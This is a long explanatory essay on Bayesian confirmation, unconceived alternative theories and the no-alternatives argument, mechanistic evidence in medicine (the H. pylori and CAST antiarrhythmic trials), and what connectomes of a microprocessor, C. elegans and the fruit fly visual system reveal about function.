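The numerator is the candidate's prior probability multiplied by the probability of the evidence if that candidate is correct. The denominator is the sum of these products for every candidate on the list. Evidence confirms a candidate if it raises the candidate's probability.

Many textbooks leave background knowledge, K, out of Bayes' theorem to keep the formula short, but K determines which candidate mechanisms are in the sum and what their priors are. It also affects how probable each candidate makes the evidence, because a mechanism rarely predicts anything without assumptions about the instruments and the rest of the system. If no blood is flowing, for instance, a pulse at the wrist is very improbable on Harvey's account of the pulse, but not on Galen's.

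### Six candidates and one result

Suppose there are six possible mechanisms, all equally likely. An experiment would give a particular result with probability 0.9 under three of them and 0.1 under the other three. The investigator favours one of the first three, and the result occurs. Since the priors are equal, they cancel, and the favoured mechanism's probability rises from 0.17 to 0.9 ÷ (3 × 0.9 + 3 × 0.1) = 0.30. The result confirms the favoured mechanism, but it confirms two rivals by the same amount.

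Suppose an anatomist had already shown that those two rivals need a connection that doesn't exist. Four candidates would remain, and the same result would give the favoured one a probability of 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 3 × 0.1) = 0.75. The investigator would get the same answer if she learned the anatomy after the experiment.

Background knowledge can also make a result uninformative. If the anatomist had instead ruled out the three mechanisms that predict the result weakly, each of the remaining three would have a probability of one third both before and after the experiment.

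Knowledge of instruments affects confirmation by changing how probable the evidence is under each mechanism. Suppose four candidates remain, but the investigator learns that half the time her equipment shows this result whatever the mechanism is. The result then has probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.95 under the favoured mechanism and 0.55 under each of the others, so the probability of the favoured mechanism given the result is only 0.37.

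So far the investigator has assumed that the true mechanism is on her list. If she isn't sure, she can reserve some probability for "none of these", which philosophers call the catch-all hypothesis. Say she gives 0.2 to this hypothesis and 0.2 to each of the four listed mechanisms. To use the theorem, she now needs the probability of the result if none of her mechanisms is true. The favoured mechanism ends up with a probability of 0.43 if she sets this value at 0.9, and 0.69 if she sets it at 0.1.

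| Background knowledge | Favoured mechanism before the result | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Six equally likely candidates | 0.17 | 0.30 |
| The two strong rivals are impossible | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| The three weak rivals are impossible | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| The two strong rivals are impossible, and the equipment is unreliable | 0.25 | 0.37 |
| The two strong rivals are impossible, and 0.2 goes to a catch-all that predicts the result | 0.20 | 0.43 |
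| The same, but the catch-all predicts the opposite | 0.20 | 0.69 |

The last two rows differ only in a number that nobody can calculate. The investigator can work out what each listed mechanism predicts, but "none of these" covers every mechanism she hasn't thought of, and those may predict anything. She can at least report the range from 0.43 to 0.69 instead of the 0.75 she would get by ignoring those mechanisms.

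### Zero probabilities and double counting

A mechanism with a prior of zero keeps a probability of zero whatever the evidence, because any number multiplied by zero is zero. If the anatomist overlooked a connection and one of the excluded mechanisms is the true one, the investigator can't correct the error by applying the theorem. She has to notice the mistake in some other way and revise her background knowledge.

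A small prior avoids this problem. Suppose a mechanism starts at one in a thousand, and four independent results are each nine times as probable under it as under its rivals. Its probability rises to about 0.87. Keeping a doubtful candidate on the list also takes little probability away from the others. If the investigator had given each of the two strong rivals 0.01 instead of zero, her favoured mechanism would have ended at 0.71 instead of 0.75. Statisticians call the advice to avoid zero priors Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell's plea to the Church of Scotland in 1650 to think it possible that they might be mistaken. The rule still allows a prior of zero for what is logically impossible.

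Investigators also have to avoid counting the same knowledge twice. The anatomical finding raised the favoured mechanism's probability from 0.17 to 0.25 by removing two rivals. Once the finding is part of K, its probability is 1 under every remaining candidate, so it can't raise the probability of any of them again. The mistake is easy to make when different people do the work, for instance if one researcher uses the anatomy to draw up the shortlist and a colleague later cites it as support for the favoured mechanism.

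Counting the same result twice can cause a large error. If the investigator reached 0.75 partly because of her experimental result and then entered that result into the theorem as if it were new, she would arrive at 0.96.

Read strictly, this rule implies that a fact we already know can't confirm a new theory, as Clark Glymour pointed out in 1980. For example, astronomers had known for decades that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly more than Newton's theory allows before Einstein explained the extra shift in 1915. If the extra shift was already part of K, it had probability 1 and couldn't confirm Einstein's theory, yet most physicists think it did. One answer is to take the old fact out of K and ask how probable the theory would have been without it. This is reasonable as long as the fact counts only once, but it can be hard to say what else people would have believed if they hadn't known the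 fact.

### A black crow that counts against black crows

A black raven seems to be evidence, however slight, that all ravens are black. The philosopher Carl Hempel showed that, strangely, a white shoe is evidence for this too if the instances of a generalisation always support it. The shoe is an instance of "everything that isn't black isn't a raven", so it supports that statement, and therefore also the logically equivalent "all ravens are black".

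The statistician I. J. Good thought the mistake was in the assumption about instances. In *The White Shoe Is a Red Herring* (1967), he replaces the ravens with crows and asks us to suppose that we live in one of two worlds. One world has 100 black crows, no other crows and a million other birds. The other has 1,000 black crows, one white crow and a million other birds. Somebody picks a bird at random from all the birds in our world, and it is a black crow.

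The chance of observing a black crow is about 1 in 10,000 in the first world and about 1 in 1,000 in the second, which has a white crow. If the two worlds were equally likely at first, observing a black crow lowers the probability that all crows are black from 0.5 to about 0.09.

Good also explains why the opposite seems true, by splitting the observation into two parts. Learning that the bird is a crow favours the world with many crows by a factor of about ten. Its colour then favours the world where all crows are black, but only by a factor of 1.001, since 1,000 of the 1,001 crows in the other world are black too. People who find it obvious that a black crow supports the generalisation are probably thinking only of the second part. They would be right if the bird had been picked from among the crows, so the investigator has to know how the bird was picked as well as what the worlds contain.

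Hempel (1967) replied in *The White Shoe* that his assumption concerned only the statement that something is a crow and black, "considered by itself and without reference to any other information". Good had added a great deal of information about the two worlds. Hempel thought it undeniable that the statement alone supports the generalisation.

Good answered in 1968 by imagining an extremely intelligent newborn baby who knows logic and the definition of a crow but nothing about the world. The baby might think it very unlikely that crows exist, and if there are none, it is trivially true that all crows are black. If crows do exist, they might well come in several colours. Learning that there is a black crow could therefore make the baby less confident that all crows are black.

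Hempel is right that Good's two worlds don't refute a claim about evidence assessed without any background knowledge. But it is hard to see how anyone could apply such a claim. To say how probable a black crow is if the generalisation is true, we need some idea of how many crows there are and how we came across this one. Scientists who study mechanisms always have some such knowledge, so Good's example is the better guide for them.

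### Theories that nobody has thought of

The catch-all hypothesis is at the centre of a long dispute about whether scientists should believe their best theories. The philosopher Kyle Stanford began his side of it in 2001 with *Refusing the Devil's Bargain* and developed it in a book in 2006. He summarises it in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*. The argument has four steps:

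1. Scientists often support a fundamental theory by eliminating its known rivals.
2. This works only if they have thought of all the serious candidates.
3. In the past they repeatedly hadn't. The evidence that supported Aristotle's mechanics also supported later theories that nobody had yet conceived, and the same was true of Descartes's mechanics and Newton's.
4. Scientists today are probably in the same position, so they should not believe that their fundamental theories are true.

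The rival theories Stanford has in mind need only fit the evidence available at the time. Later evidence may well decide between them, but he expects that new unconceived rivals will exist by then. He does not rely on the familiar philosophical claim that every theory has a rival that fits all possible observations. Philosophers can easily invent such rivals, for example by supposing that powerful beings manipulate everything we see, but doing so casts doubt on all knowledge equally.

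Ruhmkorff shows in *Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem* that if there is probably an unconceived theory at least as plausible as the best known one, the catch-all (the hypothesis that some unconceived theory is true) must be at least as probable as the best known theory. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of the best known theory then can't rise above about one half, even if scientists eliminate every other known theory. In the worked example, the favoured mechanism and the catch-all both have a prior of 0.2. If both predict the result and the anatomist eliminates the three remaining mechanisms, the favoured one ends at 0.5. More experiments may not help, because it is hard to find evidence against theories that nobody has formulated.

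The theorem also doesn't determine how to change the probabilities when somebody thinks of a new theory. One option, which the philosopher John Earman called "shaving off", is to take the new theory's probability out of the catch-all and leave the other theories' probabilities unchanged. The other is to reset all the probabilities. But finding one unconceived theory is no reason to think it was the last, and might even be a reason to expect more.

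Critics usually reply to Stanford by asking for an actual rival theory. Philip Kitcher, for instance, would give up confidence in a theory only if somebody produced a serious alternative. This seems too demanding. A detective who has overlooked half the guests at a house shouldn't be confident about her suspect just because nobody has named another.

Ruhmkorff has a better objection. He thinks the historical cases show at most that people are bad at noticing plausible alternatives when they exist, which doesn't imply that such alternatives exist now. He adds that Stanford can't easily say which inferences his own argument affects. Stanford exempts cases where scientists have a clearly stated and complete list of possibilities, but if people are bad at judging when a list is complete, they may also be bad at recognising these cases.

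Even a complete list of hypotheses may be of little use if its entries are vague. "The Earth's rotation fully explains the apparent motion of the Sun" and "it doesn't" cover every possibility, but the second predicts nothing in particular. In Ruhmkorff's other example, researchers once argued over whether modern humans evolved in Africa alone or in several regions. As genetic data accumulated, the dispute shifted to many hypotheses about how much different early populations interbred, and the original options were too crude to test.

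Structural knowledge can sometimes produce a complete and specific list of hypotheses, such as the 25 causal graphs on three variables. An investigator may be unable to choose between graphs in the same equivalence class, but she knows she hasn't left one out. The catch-all hypothesis, that the truth is something not on the list, can then be true only if an assumption behind the list is false, such as the assumption that there are no hidden causes.

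### Whether a failed search is evidence

If scientists have searched hard for a rival theory and found none, this might be a reason to think that few rivals exist. Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2014), in *The No Alternatives Argument*, try to prove that it is. They ask whether a theory is empirically adequate, meaning that it agrees with all past and future observations. They count as alternatives only theories that meet the same theoretical constraints, fit the existing data and make different predictions for some future experiments. Their proof rests on five assumptions:

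1. Given the number of alternatives, the failure of the search says nothing more about whether the theory is adequate.
2. The difficulty of the problem is independent of the number of alternatives.
3. A search is no more likely to fail when there are more alternatives, and no less likely to fail when the problem is harder.
4. A theory is no more likely to be adequate when it has more alternatives.
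5. For at least two possible numbers of alternatives, the smaller number makes both the theory's adequacy and the failure of the search strictly more probable (the latter at some level of difficulty).

From these assumptions it follows that a failed search raises the probability that the theory is adequate. Write yₖ for the probability that there are k alternatives and dⱼ for the probability that the problem has difficulty j. Let tₖ be the probability that the theory is adequate if there are k alternatives, and fₖⱼ the probability that the search fails at that number and difficulty. The failed search confirms the theory if the two occur together more often than they would by chance, and the difference is

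½ Σ dⱼ yᵢ yₖ (tᵢ − tₖ)(fᵢⱼ − fₖⱼ)

where the sum runs over all difficulties and all pairs of different numbers i and k. If i is smaller than k, neither bracket can be negative, and if i is larger, neither can be positive. Their product is therefore never negative, and the fifth assumption makes it positive at least once. The result still holds if there might be infinitely many alternatives, provided that this isn't certain.

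Suppose a theory has either few alternatives or many, with equal probability, and has a 0.8 chance of being adequate in the first case and 0.2 in the second. Its prior probability is then 0.5. On an easy problem, a search for alternatives might fail with probability 0.9 if there are few and 0.5 if there are many. On a hard problem, the figures might be 0.95 and 0.9, because scientists would usually miss the alternatives even if there were many. A failed search then raises the theory's probability to 0.59 if the problem is easy, but only to 0.51 if it is hard.

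Scientists often don't know how hard their problem is. If both levels of difficulty are equally likely, the failed search raises the probability that the theory is right from 0.5 to 0.54, and the probability that the problem is hard from 0.5 to 0.57. The failure is then stronger evidence that the problem is hard than that the theory is right. Dawid and colleagues accept that this can happen, and that their argument needs further support before it carries much weight.

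Stanford could accept the theorem and still reject most of what people might want to conclude from it. He could agree that a failed search is relevant only through what it indicates about the number of alternatives, and that a theory is less likely to be right when there are more of them. His historical cases bear on the fifth assumption. If scientists nearly always miss the alternatives that exist, a search fails about as often when there are many as when there are few, so its failure gives the theory almost no support. For example, before 1961 biochemists had no serious alternative to a high-energy intermediate in oxidative phosphorylation, although they could have thought of the correct one.

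The assumption that difficulty is independent of the number of alternatives is also doubtful. A field far removed from observation may be both hard to work in and compatible with many theories. If easy problems always have few alternatives and hard ones always have many, the search in the example fails with probability 0.9 in both cases, so its failure confirms nothing. Herzberg (2014), in *A note on "The no alternatives argument"*, pointed out this assumption and proved a more general version of the theorem.

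Dawid and his co-authors argue that a failed search increases confidence, while Stanford argues that confidence in the truth of fundamental theories should stay low. Both could be right, since confidence in a theory might rise only from 0.10 to 0.12. Empirical adequacy is also a weaker property than truth, because a theory can predict all observations correctly and still be wrong about what produces them.

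How much a failed search for alternatives confirms a theory depends on what scientists believed beforehand about the number of alternatives. Tushar Menon argues that the confirmation is significant only if these prior probabilities are tuned implausibly. Dawid replies in *Does the No Alternatives Argument Need Gerrymandering to Be Significant?* that the necessary priors are reasonable in a successful field of research. van Basshuysen (2015), in *Dawid et al.'s [2015] no alternatives argument*, makes the more basic objection that the proof can't persuade an empiricist who doesn't already accept that theories can gain support without new observations of what they describe.

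Dawid and colleagues suggest basing the priors on the track record of similar theories. If theories of a certain kind have repeatedly made correct predictions, scientists in that area probably had few alternatives. Particle physicists believed for decades that only something like the Higgs mechanism could explain their data, and they found the Higgs particle in 2012. They had been confident about the general principle but not about any particular version of it.

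Stanford also argues from a track record, but he uses the record of fundamental theories in general. The disagreement is therefore partly about which past cases resemble the present one. For someone looking for a mechanism, the most useful record is probably how often her own field's lists of candidates turned out to be missing the right one.

### Correlations and mechanisms in medicine

Doctors face these questions in practice when they decide whether a treatment works. Since the 1990s, the evidence-based medicine movement has ranked kinds of evidence, usually with randomised trials and systematic reviews of trials at the top. Reasoning from mechanisms is near the bottom or missing. One hierarchy used for training, reproduced in *Establishing causal claims in medicine* (Williamson 2019), puts animal and test-tube research below opinions.

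Russo and Williamson (2007), in *Interpreting Causality in the Health Sciences*, argued that to establish a causal claim in medicine, researchers normally have to establish both that the supposed cause and effect are correlated and that some mechanism linking them can account for the correlation. The correlation has to hold among people who are alike in other factors that might explain it. Researchers have to establish that the mechanism exists, but they don't need to know its details. "Normally" allows for exceptions, such as a cause that makes no difference because something else would have produced the effect anyway.

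The argument for the thesis is that many things besides causation can produce a correlation. Coeliac disease and HIV, for example, became more common over the same period for unrelated reasons. Knowledge of mechanisms helps researchers judge which of these explanations is plausible, and so how probable the correlation would be without a causal link.

Williamson illustrates this with mobile phones. The largest study of phones and cancer found a correlation between the highest levels of call time and certain cancers, and a large Swedish study confirmed it. The International Agency for Research on Cancer considered the evidence for a mechanism weak, so it thought chance or bias was the most likely explanation for the correlation. It concluded that phones might cause cancer but that nobody had established that they do.

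Critics object that doctors have often been confident about mechanisms and wrong about treatments. The philosopher Miriam Solomon gives the example of oestrogen, which improves blood fat levels. Researchers therefore predicted that it would reduce deaths from heart disease, but it didn't. According to *Reinforced reasoning in medicine* (Auker‐Howlett and Wilde, 2019), Solomon concludes that knowledge of mechanisms is useful for proposing treatments but is not evidence that they work. Her conclusion revives the old division between discovery and justification, which most scholars of mechanisms reject.

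Jeremy Howick accepts reasoning from mechanisms as evidence if researchers know enough about the mechanism to predict how it will respond to a new treatment, but he thinks they rarely do. Alex Broadbent considers finding mechanisms "a good goal, but a lousy method" for establishing causes.

Auker‐Howlett and Wilde reply that these objections apply only to mechanisms considered alone. A mechanism may have other effects that cancel the expected one, and a trial shows the overall result. A correlation may have a non-causal explanation, and a known mechanism makes that less likely. Their example is hepatitis C treatment. Ordinary interferon leaves the body so quickly that a patient who takes three doses a week still has two days without a useful amount, while the virus multiplies rapidly. Chemists found that attaching a polymer to the drug keeps it in the body for longer. Auker‐Howlett and Wilde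 argue that knowledge of this mechanism was part of the evidence for the new treatment, along with patients' better results.

Howick also worries that giving more weight to mechanisms would help drug companies get weak treatments approved. Critics cite aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug that American regulators approved in 2021 largely on mechanistic evidence and its maker later abandoned. Jones, Trofimov and colleagues (2026) answer in *Can Evidential Pluralism mitigate bias and motivated reasoning?* that their approach, which grew out of the thesis, raises the standard of proof because researchers have to establish a mechanism as well as a correlation. They also argue that clinical comparisons and studies of mechanisms tend to have different biases, so combining them is more reliable than using either alone.

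The practical difference between the two sides depends on what can establish that a mechanism exists. Williamson lists randomised trials among possible sources of evidence for mechanisms. If a large, well-run trial can rule out the other explanations of a correlation, it may show by itself that some mechanism is at work. The thesis then requires no laboratory research in such cases, and the disagreement with evidence-based medicine is mostly about cases where the trials are small, flawed or missing. A reviewer also has to avoid counting such a trial as two independent pieces of evidence just because it supports both the correlation and the existence of a mechanism.

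### Bacteria in the stomach

Williamson argues that a causal claim can meet the usual standards and still be false. Williamson's example is stomach ulcers, which researchers once blamed mainly on stress. Doctors also blamed excess acid, and from the 1970s they had drugs that healed ulcers by reducing it. Few looked for an infection, because they believed the stomach was too acidic for bacteria to live there.

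Several researchers had seen spiral bacteria in stomachs since the late nineteenth century. In 1954 the American physician Eddy Palmer examined samples from more than 1,000 patients and found none, which seemed to confirm that the earlier sightings were contamination. But he had used an ordinary stain that shows these bacteria poorly. In 1979 the Australian pathologist Robin Warren began to notice them in samples from inflamed stomachs, and he later used a silver stain to make them easier to see.

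Warren and his colleague Barry Marshall then studied 100 patients and found the bacterium, now called *Helicobacter pylori*, in 58 of them. In 1984 they reported that it was present in almost all the patients with ulcers or active chronic inflammation. Someone certain that the stomach is sterile could only attribute this result to contamination. Someone who thought an infection merely unlikely should have taken it more seriously, but would still have had to consider whether the infection caused the ulcers or the ulcers made the stomach easier to infect.

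In 1984 Marshall tested the direction of causation by drinking a culture of the bacterium after an examination had shown that his stomach was healthy. Within about ten days it was inflamed. This was evidence that the bacterium can infect and inflame a healthy stomach, but he didn't develop an ulcer.

Researchers also worked out how the bacterium survives. It makes large amounts of urease, an enzyme that breaks down urea into carbon dioxide and ammonia, and the ammonia neutralises the acid around it. It also swims into the mucus lining the stomach, which is less acidic. In 1991 Kathryn Eaton and her colleagues reported that a strain without working urease failed to infect piglets. The general belief that stomach acid kills bacteria was mostly true, but it had an unknown exception.

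Knowing about urease removed the main reason for thinking the infection impossible, which made it much less plausible that the bacteria in the samples were contamination. It didn't show that the bacteria cause ulcers. The best evidence for that came from treating patients. In a trial that Marshall and his colleagues published in 1988, ulcers came back within a year in 84 per cent of patients who still had the bacterium after treatment, and in 21 per cent of those who had got rid of it. The researchers assigned the treatments at random, but not which patients would lose the bacterium, so some other difference between these two groups could have caused the difference in relapse rates.

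A 1993 trial by Enno Hentschel and his colleagues avoided this problem. All the patients received a drug that reduces acid, and a randomly chosen half also received antibiotics. Ulcers returned within a year in 8 per cent of those given antibiotics and 86 per cent of the others. In 1994 an expert panel at the US National Institutes of Health recommended antibiotics for infected patients with ulcers.

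The false belief in a sterile stomach probably delayed this by discouraging people from looking, but it wasn't the only reason for caution in the 1980s. Most infected people never get an ulcer, reducing acid healed ulcers, and the strongest trials came late. A sceptic in 1984 could reasonably have asked for more evidence, as long as she was willing to be persuaded by it.

### Suppressing extra heartbeats

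Doctors treating heart attacks in the 1980s had a mechanism that looked more secure. Survivors with many extra beats from the heart's lower chambers were more likely to die suddenly, usually because their heart rhythm failed. Drugs such as encainide and flecainide suppressed the extra beats. This seemed to imply that the drugs would prevent deaths, so many doctors prescribed them.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this reasoning. The researchers first gave patients a drug, then selected only those whose extra beats it suppressed and randomly assigned them to continue the drug or take a placebo. They stopped this part of the trial early, in 1989, and Debra Echt and her colleagues published the full count in 1991. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on encainide or flecainide had died (8.3 per cent), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5 per cent).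 Disturbances of heart rhythm, which the drugs were supposed to prevent, killed 43 patients on the drugs and 16 on placebo.

The doctors were right that the drugs suppressed the extra beats, since the researchers had checked this in every patient. They were also right that the beats predicted death. But the beats may have been mainly a sign of a damaged heart rather than a cause of death. The drugs also slow the electrical signal through the heart muscle. The usual explanation for the deaths is that, in a scarred heart, this slowing can let the signal circle round and start a fatal rhythm.

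Howick cites these drugs against the Russo-Williamson thesis, arguing that its supporters' approach would have favoured approving them because they suppressed the beats. Under the thesis as Russo and Williamson state it, however, the drugs would not have counted as effective, because nobody had established before CAST that patients who took them lived longer. The case is a much stronger objection to relying on a mechanism alone. But Howick could fairly reply that people convinced by a mechanism may not wait for evidence of the correlation.

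The design of CAST shows how strong that conviction was. The researchers originally planned a one-sided statistical test, which looks only for a benefit, because they thought it very unlikely that the drugs would do harm. The safety monitoring board insisted on a limit for harm as well.

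## What a wiring diagram tells about function

Doctors misjudged the drugs for extra heartbeats partly because they knew only some of the steps between the drug and the patient's survival. In a few systems, investigators have a full or nearly full record of the parts and their connections, so they can check whether complete structural knowledge would prevent such mistakes. Neuroscientists call this record a connectome when the system is a nervous system. The hardest part is knowing whether an explanation drawn from a connectome is right, so it helps to start with a system that people designed.

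### Neuroscience methods on a microprocessor

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, studied the MOS 6502, a chip that ran early home computers and game consoles. Engineers had already photographed the chip under a microscope and traced the connections among its 3,510 transistors, which act as switches. A program based on the resulting wiring diagram simulates the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire. Jonas and Kording started up three games on the simulated chip, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, and treated them as if they were three behaviours of an animal.

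Engineers explain the chip in levels. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and switches on the parts that carry it out, such as a unit that adds the numbers in two small stores called registers. That unit contains adders, which consist of logic gates, which in turn consist of transistors. Jonas and Kording wanted to see how much of this explanation they could recover with standard methods from neuroscience.

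They first damaged the chip by fixing one transistor at a time in its "on" state, and checked whether each game still drew its first picture. Damaging any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and damaging any one of 1,560 stopped all three games. Another 200 transistors were necessary for two games and 186 for only one. (The published counts add up to one more than the number of transistors.) Each transistor in the last group performs a simple operation, such as part of an addition, that only one of the games needed while starting up, so it would be misleading to call some of them "Donkey Kong transistors", as a neuroscientist might. As with the silencing of Nif in zebra finches, the damage showed that a behaviour depends on a part but not what the part contributes.

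Jonas and Kording then recorded the chip's activity, counting each switch from off to on as a "spike". A few transistors spiked at rates closely related to the brightness of the pixel most recently displayed, much as some visual neurons respond to particular patterns of light. None of the five transistors they show as examples has anything directly to do with brightness. The relation probably arose because the stages of the game differ both in brightness and in what the chip is computing. Average activity in different regions of the chip also had rhythms similar to brain waves, but these were by-products of the computation.

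Two other methods came closer. Granger causality tests whether the past of one signal helps to predict another signal, beyond what that other signal's own past predicts. Jonas and Kording used it and correctly found that the registers affect the accumulator, a store for the results of arithmetic. But they also found a link between two parts of the decoder that work independently, and in Pitfall they missed the accumulator's effect on the registers. The second method compressed the activity of all the transistors into six patterns, some of which matched the chip's clock and the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. Jonas and Kording could recognise these only by comparing the patterns with 25 signals whose purpose they already knew, and nobody has such a list for a brain.

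They had also tried to infer the chip's functions from its wiring. An algorithm that groups parts by their connections sorted the transistors around three registers into types, some of which matched real differences in use. One type, for instance, consisted of the transistors that hold a value from one clock tick to the next. But this sorting falls far short of revealing the cycle of fetching, decoding and executing instructions.

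Every transistor follows a simple rule that engineers know, so the wiring diagram was enough to simulate the chip exactly. Complete structural knowledge therefore allowed perfect prediction but provided very little explanation. The analysis didn't recover the levels in between, the adders and registers, which are made of many transistors and don't appear in a list of single ones.

Jonas and Kording's results show that brightness tuning and regional rhythms can appear in a system where they reveal almost nothing about the computation, so finding them in a brain is weak evidence that they matter there. Jonas and Kording don't claim to prove that the methods fail on brains, and results from a processor couldn't prove that, because brains are very different. Neurons are noisy, come in hundreds of types and typically have thousands of times more inputs than a transistor, and evolution didn't design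 them in neat modules. Jonas and Kording agree that people should be careful about generalising, but they see little reason to expect the methods to work better on brains, which are more complicated in most of these respects.

The analysts also did without knowledge that any engineer would use. An engineer would run a program that only adds and see which transistors it needs. Jonas and Kording accept this too, writing that damaging transistors would have been more informative if they had controlled the code, and that they could have looked for adders if they had known that processors contain them. Neuroscientists usually try to design tasks that isolate one ability, so starting up three video games is a harsh test of their methods. But calling the test harsh for this reason means accepting that the wiring and unlimited recordings were not enough. The analysts also needed a stock of likely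 modules, which Darden thinks scientists draw on when they discover mechanisms.

### A worm with a known wiring diagram

The roundworm *C. elegans* is about a millimetre long and, in its usual hermaphrodite form, has 302 neurons. In 1986 John White and his colleagues published a diagram of the connections between these neurons, the first for any animal. According to Emmons's *The beginning of connectomics* (2015), the work was part of a programme to find out how genes build a nervous system and how a nervous system creates behaviour. The worm looked like an easy case because biologists can identify each neuron, the wiring is much the same in every worm, and the animal's behaviour is fairly simple.

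Nearly four decades later, *Comprehensive analysis of the C. elegans connectome reveals novel circuits and functions* (Emmons, 2024) still described the circuits behind the worm's behaviour as incompletely understood and the functions of many neurons as unknown. The wiring has still been a useful source of hypotheses. Emmons divided an updated diagram into ten groups of closely linked neurons, which correspond roughly to broad kinds of behaviour, and used the connections to suggest functions for neurons that nobody had studied.

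Gaps in the diagram caused some, but not all, of the difficulty. *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* (2011) reports that the original reconstruction left out many connections in the nerve cord along the worm's belly. Researchers had filled these gaps by assuming, without good reason, that a few neurons were typical of the rest.

In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) measured how signals travel between neurons. They used light to activate neurons in the worm's head and recorded which other neurons responded, how strongly, how quickly and in which direction. Their measurements cover 23,433 pairs of neurons and differ from what models based on the anatomy predict. Using mutant worms, they traced part of the difference to extrasynaptic signalling, in which a neuron releases chemicals that affect cells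 it has no synapse with.

In the worm, one neuron can directly affect another without a synapse between them. Constraining a causal graph by ruling out a direct effect wherever the connectome shows no synapse would therefore exclude some real effects. Schubert and colleagues found that such errors can do more harm as their number grows.

Researchers have had more success by combining the wiring with recordings. *A data-driven biophysical network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* (2025) describes a model of about 15 neurons closely involved in crawling forwards and backwards, and more than 100 neurons that send them signals. Whole-brain recordings constrain the parameter values that the wiring doesn't determine. The model switches between forward crawling and reversal in the same seemingly random way as a real worm.

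The researchers used recordings to build the model, so its agreement with similar recordings is weaker evidence than a prediction made without them would be. A later version, described in *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics*, comes closer to an independent test. Without outside signals, the simulated neurons for forward crawling settled at higher levels of activity than those for reversal, and another group had also found a bias towards forward movement in the worm's network.

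### Predicting activity in the fly's visual system

The best evidence that wiring can predict activity comes from the fruit fly. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) modelled the pathways that detect motion. They combined partial connectomes of the optic lobe, the region behind the eye, into one diagram of 64 cell types. The optic lobe repeats nearly the same circuit for each facet of the eye, so they tiled this diagram across 721 columns to build a network of 45,669 neurons and about 1.5 million connections.

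The voltage V of each model neuron changes according to a simple equation:

τ × dV/dt = −V + V₀ + Σⱼ sⱼ × aⱼ × nⱼ × max(0, Vⱼ)

Here nⱼ is the number of synapses from neuron j, taken from the connectome. The sign sⱼ is +1 if those synapses excite the neuron and −1 if they inhibit it. Other researchers had worked out these signs from the neurotransmitters and receptors involved. Light adds a further input to the photoreceptors. The connectome doesn't supply the strength of a single synapse (aⱼ), the neuron's resting voltage (V₀) or its response time (τ). Lappalainen and colleagues reduced these unknowns to only 734 free parameters by assuming that all neurons of a type share the same resting voltage and response time, and that all connections between the same two types have the same strength per synapse.

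To choose the parameter values, the researchers assumed that the task was to detect motion. They showed the model film clips and adjusted the parameters until a second, small network could compute from the model's activity how each part of the picture was moving. The second network received the activity at only one instant at a time, so it couldn't detect motion by itself. The researchers trained 50 versions of the model without using any recordings from flies, then compared the ten that did the task best with the results of 26 experimental studies.

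Earlier experiments had established whether each of 32 cell types responds more to light getting brighter or dimmer. The median prediction of the models was right for all 32, and the single best model was right for 30. The models also correctly predicted that T4 cells respond to bright edges moving in a particular direction, that T5 cells do the same for dark edges, and that their input cells aren't selective for direction. The best-performing group of models was clearly wrong about one of these input cells, Tm4. In those models a brief flash excites it, but in real flies the flash has the opposite effect.

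The researchers then removed some of the information to see what the predictions depend on:

| What the model included | Brighter or dimmer | Whether T4 and T5 detect direction | Which direction they prefer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full wiring, signs and training on the task | Accurate | Accurate | Accurate |
| Full wiring and signs, random parameters | Accurate | Poor | Poor |
| Connections and signs without synapse counts, and training | Accurate | Accurate | Poor |
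| Only which cell types connect, and training | Poor | Poor | Poor |

The 32 correct answers about brightness are therefore weaker evidence for the whole method than they seem, because a model with the right wiring and signs produces them even with random parameters. Predicting direction, however, required both the wiring and the task.

Even both together didn't always leave a single answer. T4c, one of the four kinds of T4 cell, prefers upward motion in real flies. Across the 50 trained models, it preferred upward motion in one group, downward motion in a second and no direction in a third. The upward group did the task best, but its average error was only 0.4 per cent lower than that of the downward group, which is too small a difference to choose a mechanism on that basis alone.

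The two direction-selective groups also differ in the responses of two other cell types, Mi4 and Mi9, which inhibit T4. In the upward group, Mi4 responds to brightening and Mi9 to dimming, as in real flies. In the downward group, these preferences are reversed. An experimenter who records only from T4c can therefore choose between the groups and also infer how Mi4 and Mi9 respond. One recording can settle several questions because the wiring links their answers, much as one known arrow in a causal graph can fix the direction of others.

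The test depended partly on existing knowledge. Lappalainen and colleagues knew that this circuit detects motion, and most of the cells they could check were already well studied. Recording from cells that nobody has recorded before will be a stronger test. Based on the models, one such type, TmY3, may detect motion through a separate pathway from T4 and T5.

### What wiring excludes and what it leaves open

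The fly model has about two billion ordered pairs of neurons, and fewer than one in a thousand of them are connected in the connectome. A proposed mechanism that relies on a synapse between any other pair is wrong, unless the connectome is wrong about that pair. Wiring can also rule out functions. To detect direction, a cell needs inputs from several columns, arranged unevenly. Lappalainen and colleagues estimate that only 19 of the 64 cell types have such inputs. The models predict that only 12 types are selective for direction, so having these inputs isn't sufficient.

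Connection strengths are much harder to determine. *Ring Attractor Dynamics Emerge from a Spiking Model* describes a simulation of a circuit in which a "bump" of activity moves round to track the direction a fly is facing. The researchers kept the wiring fixed and varied the synapse strengths at random, typically by about 20 per cent. The circuit showed 15 different modes of activity. Three were nearly silent, five resembled seizures, and only two had a bump with all the main properties found in experiments.

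A network with fewer connections has fewer strengths to get wrong. Lappalainen and colleagues tested this with artificial networks that recognise handwritten digits. For each network they built a copy with the same connections but unknown strengths, trained it on the same task, and compared the activity of matching neurons. When the networks had 10 per cent of the possible connections, the median correlation was 0.85. At 80 per cent it fell to 0.38. When the copies also had rough estimates of the strengths, the median correlation stayed above 0.9 however dense the network was. The fly model is somewhere between the copies with estimates and those without, because synapse counts give the relative strengths of some connections but not their absolute strengths.

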